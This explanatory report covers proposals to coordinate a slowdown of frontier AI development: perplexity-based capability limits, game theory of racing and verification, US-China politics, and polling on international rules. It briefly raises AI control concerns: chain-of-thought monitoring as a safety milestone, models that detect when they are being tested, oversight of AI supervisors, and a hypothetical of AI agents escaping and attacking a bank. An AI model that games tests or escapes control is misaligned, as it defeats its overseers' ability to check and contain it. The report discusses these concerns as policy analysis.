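Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would have to reach a safety milestone before exceeding their first common limit on capability, and would then agree on the next limit and milestone. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that contains the proposal, gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of the first milestone. The proposal directly addresses the complaint that safety is not keeping pace, because developers could not pass each limit until they had reached the safety milestone for it.

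He suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

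So small changes in the score can accompany very large changes in ability, and Pachocki warns that this gap could widen. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach that floor, the score will improve more slowly, and each gain will represent a larger increase in intelligence. Developers could set a limit slightly below today's score and find that they had allowed far more progress than they intended.

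Rivals would also struggle to use OpenAI's numbers, because Pachocki measured perplexity on OpenAI's internal code, which other companies can't test their models on. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Developers could agree on a shared test text, but they would have to keep it secret, since a model that had trained on it would score too well.

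### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

The case for coordination resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below, with A's first, show how much each company values each outcome, including profit, safety and everything else it cares about.

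| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 1, though each would score 3 if both slowed down.

Verification can make an agreement to slow down stable. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a company racing in secret early enough for the other to start racing too. The cheat then scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of:

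4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3, the score for keeping the agreement, whenever d is greater than one third, so inspectors would not need to catch every cheat. But verification alone doesn't get an agreement started, because a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

A conditional pledge helps because each company promises to slow down only if the other makes the same promise. If both sign, both score 3. If only one signs, the pledge never takes effect, and both race and score 1, as they would have anyway. Signing can't leave a company worse off unless the other breaks its word, which is why the pledge still needs verification.

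A government could also fine any company that races. With these scores, a fine worth more than 1 point would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. This helps explain why the July signatories appealed to a government instead of asking their employers to trust each other.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the conditional pledge to individual researchers. Each would promise to stop work on capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory, including Chinese ones, promised the same. A website would publish the totals but keep names secret until the numbers were high enough. Participants could still lose their jobs, and some foreign staff in the United States would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas. Because of these risks, signing the pledge would be much better evidence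 of serious concern than signing an open letter. The pledge is only a proposal, and its author was not in a position to organise it.

In practice, more than two developers are in the race. One reader of the pledge proposal estimated that less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders. If that estimate is right, a one-year pause by the leaders alone would let those developers overtake them.

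### Whether a company could stop anyway

Some safety researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, reply that companies could stop unilaterally. The prisoner's dilemma leads to racing only because its payoffs assume that a company would rather race alongside its rival than fall behind.

A company that believed its own work might kill everyone should lower its scores for both outcomes in which it races. If it lowered each by more than 1 point, slowing down would be its best choice whatever its rival did, as it would be with a fine. An executive who says that AI could end humanity but that competition leaves no choice therefore implies that falling behind would be worse than the danger the company adds.

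Amodei argues that Anthropic's presence makes the world safer. He says that other companies copy its safety practices, partly because job candidates favor companies that have them, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. If a careful company does make the world safer, quitting would lower its own contribution to the risk but raise the total. The argument is coherent, but the course he defends is also the most profitable one for Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily test how much riskier the industry would be without it.

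Companies have slowed down alone for short periods despite competition. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed the next stage of work on its own model by six weeks. No frontier company has tried a year-long delay, which would hurt it far more.

### What shared safety standards would involve

Countries can cooperate on safety research without solving the prisoner's dilemma, because a better safety test is useful to a country even if its rivals ignore it. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on a list of research priorities after the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, held in Singapore in May 2026. The contributors included Bengio, Russell, senior Chinese academics, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

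Their agenda covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. The last of these became a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Among the most urgent subjects were:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it
- ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems
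- protections for openly released models that users can't easily remove
- better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The contributors agreed on what to study, but their agreement did not cover which laws to pass or whether to slow AI development. They described the result as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Someone can want more research on loss of control and still think it unlikely, so the agreement is weak evidence of how many contributors believe safety is falling behind. However, the organisers held the meeting to encourage investment that would help safety research keep pace.

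They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, companies need reasons to use those methods, in addition to new discoveries. A shared standard could provide those reasons if it specified which tests a developer must run, who checks the results, what counts as failure and what happens after a failure. If the standard didn't define failure and its consequences, a developer could run the right test, do badly and release the model anyway.

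Limits on development would be harder to verify than tests. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a United Nations science brief published in June 2025, concluded that current techniques for studying the inside of a model can't reliably verify its workings for an outside party. It described computing power as one of the most promising things to verify instead. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing a company's code.

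But a limit on computing power would gradually become less effective. A METR employee quoted by thezvi said that much of the acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. If developers got twice as much from each chip, a limit on chips would allow the equivalent of twice as much computing. Pachocki's measure would reflect that improvement and is closer to what worries governments, but it would be harder to check because inspectors would need access to the model.

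### China, the United States and the United Nations

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to communicate about AI incidents, which is far less than the practitioners want. The White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China during a state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, US officials could quickly explain that the government had not ordered the attack. But neither country has to prevent such an escape or limit the models it develops.

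The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the AI dialogue between the US and China to draft guidelines for rapid advances in AI and prepare ways of verifying compliance. Amodo makes a similar case in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, noting that verification helped nuclear powers coordinate without trusting each other. However, nuclear inspectors had physical weapons and materials to track, whereas a finished AI model can be copied onto other computers.

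American officials have publicly rejected a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In terms of the payoff table, he predicts that China will race whatever the United States does. If he is right, slowing alone is a mistake and a conditional pledge would never take effect. But this is a prediction about how China would respond to an offer, and a negotiated agreement would bind the United States only if China also accepted it.

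Chinese distrust is also a serious obstacle. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei gave some grounds for this suspicion. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic had already urged American policymakers to lock in a commanding lead by 2028.

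Amodei argues that a larger lead would let democracies slow down without being overtaken. A Chinese official could reasonably see the same policy as a request to cooperate with a rival that intends to stay ahead, and ask what China would gain. Amodei calls a global agreement to pause "unlikely".

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies can't contain a global risk. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That body would have wider legitimacy than a group of American companies, but it would work only if the states with the most advanced AI let it inspect them. Andy Burnham has made control of AI the main aim of Britain's G20 presidency, which will bring the American and Chinese governments together sooner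 than a new UN body could.

### Other objections to coordination

Some opponents fear the power that coordination would create more than they fear AI. An authority that could inspect every large data centre and forbid a model could also use that power to protect favoured companies or governments. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break antitrust law, which protects customers from limits on competition. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support.

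Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that unrestrained competition is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The design of a limit affects who benefits. If every company had to improve at half its present speed, the current ranking of companies would last longer. Under a fixed ceiling like Pachocki's, weaker developers could keep improving until they caught up with the leaders. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would protect leading developers' commercial advantage, but a fixed ceiling would gradually remove it.

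People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe see mostly harm in a slowdown. That harm could be large even by Amodei's account. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If a slowdown delayed such cures by a year or two, other people would die waiting for them. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could also hurt people who have never used it.

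These objections apply less to the employees' July request, since preparing for a slowdown does not delay anything. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed it, does not know whether the world will ever need to slow AI development but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. A sceptic could still object that governments tend to use the powers they acquire, and that officials with the tools to slow AI might do so on weak evidence.

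## Public support for international rules

Most Americans want the United States to work with its allies on AI, but their views are less clear when a question mentions shared rules or the chance of falling behind China. In a seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of safety rules than others were. Their view of the risk had less effect on whether they preferred national or international rules.

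Support for international rules can mean several things. One voter might want the rules whatever China does, another only if China also follows them, and a third even if the United States loses its lead in AI because of them. Answers to a survey question that mentions only allies don't show which of these views a voter holds.

### Working with allies

In Gallup's 2025 survey, reported by Vigers and Lall, 42% of Americans wanted the United States to advance its AI technology with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries. Another 19% preferred a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% wanted the country to work alone. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

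Gallup asked about developing AI together, not about limiting it. Someone could want a joint project with Britain and Japan because it would help the three countries outpace China.

The AI Policy Institute asked about rules more directly in June 2026, when 55% of likely voters supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Of the 15 measures on which the institute compared Democrats and Republicans, this one had the least support in both parties, at 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. Independents would have to be more supportive than Democrats for the overall figure to be 55%, which would be surprising, so the true figure may be a little lower.

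In late June 2024, the institute asked 1,040 people about a more forceful policy. TIME reported that 50% of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Another 23% preferred to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

The 50% figure is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the United States would be imposing the restrictions instead of negotiating them. A voter who distrusts international bodies could choose that answer because it leaves the United States in charge. The newer question describes cooperation between friendly governments, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

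The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. According to Bryson Gillette, the most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of the companies developing the technology. People who scored lowest on the survey's test of AI knowledge put the companies first. International scientific organisations may have been popular as much for being scientific as for being international, since independent scientific organisations also did well. Governments would still have to enforce any limit that scientists recommended.

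In the same survey, 60% of adults called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 57% said the same of creating new institutions for coordination and cooperation. At least 17% must have given both answers.

### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on AI regulation. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States each compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal.

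Every proposal had three features:

- Its aim was to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Its authors were governments or technology firms.
- It would regulate AI at the national or the international level.

A respondent might have to choose between a national safety law written by the government and international rules written by companies to promote innovation.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but chose international proposals only about 3 points more often than national ones. These gaps slightly understate people's preferences. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals were national or both were international, so respondents could not express a preference between the two levels. In the remaining pairs, the international proposal must have won about 53% of the time. By the same calculation, safety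 beat innovation about 60% of the time when a pair offered one of each.

Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This is awkward for supporters of a global agreement, because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers. In most countries, people favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, where one country's AI can directly harm another.

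People who chose a national proposal may still support international rules. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and across the seven countries even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint. Many Americans could therefore be content with either national or international rules.

The samples came from opt-in online panels, and about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the analysis without them and found slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers probably made the effects look smaller than they are. Question order also affected the results. The preference for international rules was about 3 points stronger for the last of the three subjects than for the first, a difference roughly as large as the average preference.

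General attitudes to international cooperation better predicted support for international rules. Before seeing any proposals, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed were about evenly divided.

### What Americans would give up to stay ahead

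Polls on competition with China seem to disagree, mainly because pollsters count different answers. Slightly under half of adults told AP-NORC in September 2026 that competing with China should be a highly important aim of government AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) similarly reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

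Most Americans want the country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew's total is similar at 77%, made up of 34% who said "somewhat important" and 43% who gave a stronger answer.

Pew also found that 36% of adults thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 33% weren't sure. A voter who thinks China leads might support an agreement because its limits would hold China back, or might oppose any limits until the United States catches up.

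Several pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution on AI against keeping their country's lead. In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, according to elbalad.news, in the Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But respondents to Politico's poll that month were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

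| Poll | What respondents weighed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | A careful, controlled approach, or being the first country to get extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and potentially falling behind | Respondents were split |
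| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (elbalad.news) | Safety, or staying in the lead | 81% chose safety |

The Politico question may have divided people because it tied a slowdown directly to falling behind. It is easier to choose "safety" over "the lead" as a general priority, without picturing what the country would lose. The 2024 question also presented the careful approach as a way to stop the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against Americans.

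Some people, including Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher, reject the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

These questions are about what the United States should do if its rivals keep developing AI. An agreement that also slowed China would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down. Some people who told Politico that falling behind was unacceptable might therefore support one if they believed China would comply.

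### Whether people trust China to comply

In a survey from 2024 or earlier by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a potential international agreement to limit AI development. The share was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. Only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the party.

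A voter who expects China to cheat might reject any agreement, or might accept one that let inspectors into Chinese data centres. The 74% figure doesn't show how many people hold each view.

In the same survey, the share who preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, though at 33% it was still a minority. The rise was larger than the whole safety effect in the seven-country experiment, but the method was weaker. The same people answered twice, and some may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollster was interested in.

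A split-sample experiment could give a much better measure of how reciprocity (each side accepting limits because the other does) affects support. A pollster would ask one random group about limits on American companies alone, a second about the same limits on American and Chinese companies, and a third about the same limits on both, with inspectors checking compliance.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether rivals complied or whether anyone checked compliance. Their respondents read only that a proposal would regulate AI at the "international level", so one person may have pictured a treaty with China and another may have pictured rules shared by friendly democracies.

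### Whether the same people hold both views

Suppose 64% of adults in a poll say AI is developing too fast and 60% want international rules. These percentages don't prove that most people who are worried about the pace also want the rules.

In the poll, 64% of respondents said "too fast" and 60% wanted international rules, so between 24% and 60% gave both answers. The overlap is smallest if the 36% who did not say "too fast" all want the rules, and largest if everyone who wants the rules also said "too fast".

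For any two shares a and b, the limits are:

a + b − 100% ≤ overlap ≤ the smaller of a and b

The lower limit is zero if the two shares add up to less than 100%. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about a × b, or 38% in this example. Depending on the true overlap, between 38% and 94% of the people who say "too fast" would want international rules.

The closest real figures are AP-NORC's 64% for "too fast" and the AI Policy Institute's 55% for coordinating standards with allies. If both figures described the same population, between 19% and 55% of people would hold both views, or about 35% if the views were unrelated. But AP-NORC surveyed all adults in September, while the institute surveyed likely voters in June.

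In September, a Quinnipiac University poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In the same poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to compete with China in AI, elbalad.news reports. At least 46% therefore both wanted American companies to slow down or stop and thought it important to compete with China.

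These people might be especially interested in an agreement that slowed both countries, because it could give them the caution they want without their own country falling behind. Or they may just want two conflicting things and have had no reason to choose between them.

A pollster could measure the overlap directly with a cross-tabulation, which would show support for international rules separately among people who said "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". If support were 65% in the first group and 45% among everyone else, the two opinions would be clearly linked, though this wouldn't show that worry about pace causes support for the rules.

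Lundgren and Tallberg measured both concern about AI and policy preferences in the same people. Respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation, but differed less from other respondents on national and international rules. Making a proposal international increased its appeal about as much when it aimed at innovation as when it aimed at safety. People worried about AI don't seem to think international rules are especially suited to making it safe. However, the question was about risk in general, and someone who fears a race between countries may see more need for international rules than someone who fears a bad medical diagnosis.

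Differences between American parties point to a stronger link between concern about AI's pace and support for international cooperation. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast, to favour a broad coalition, and to support coordination with allies. They are also less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important. In Pew Research Center's survey, 34% of Democrats did so, compared with 54% of Republicans. Age shows part of the same pattern. Only 26% of adults under 30 thought leadership that important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over, and AP-NORC found that young adults were more worried about pace.

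But a pattern between groups may not hold for the individuals in them. Party loyalty could make Democrats both warier of AI under President Trump and friendlier to allies, without either opinion affecting the other. Among Republicans, 54% said "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll, according to Labow, and 30% chose the broad coalition in Gallup's. These shares add up to less than 100%, so in principle there could be no Republicans who hold both views.

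### Whether learning about AI risk changes opinions

The Harvard event on extinction risk in March 2026 was a small test of whether hearing about AI's dangers changes what people want done. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the same survey before and after the event.

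In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares could match answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net change of only two or three people, though there was little room for a larger one. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

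The median estimate of the risk itself also rose, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates afterwards, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The shift was largest among the 15 who had previously heard little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

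The audience had chosen to attend and was far from typical. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement about a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. People who found the talk unconvincing may also have been less likely to complete the second survey.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of social pressure or answering the same questions twice. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the study's two authors. A stronger test would randomly assign people to hear his case, a case for keeping ahead of China, both or neither.

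The survey had no questions about treaties or international rules, and a person who agrees that something should be a "global priority" commits to very little. An attendee could leave more afraid of AI and still think the United States should deal with the danger alone.
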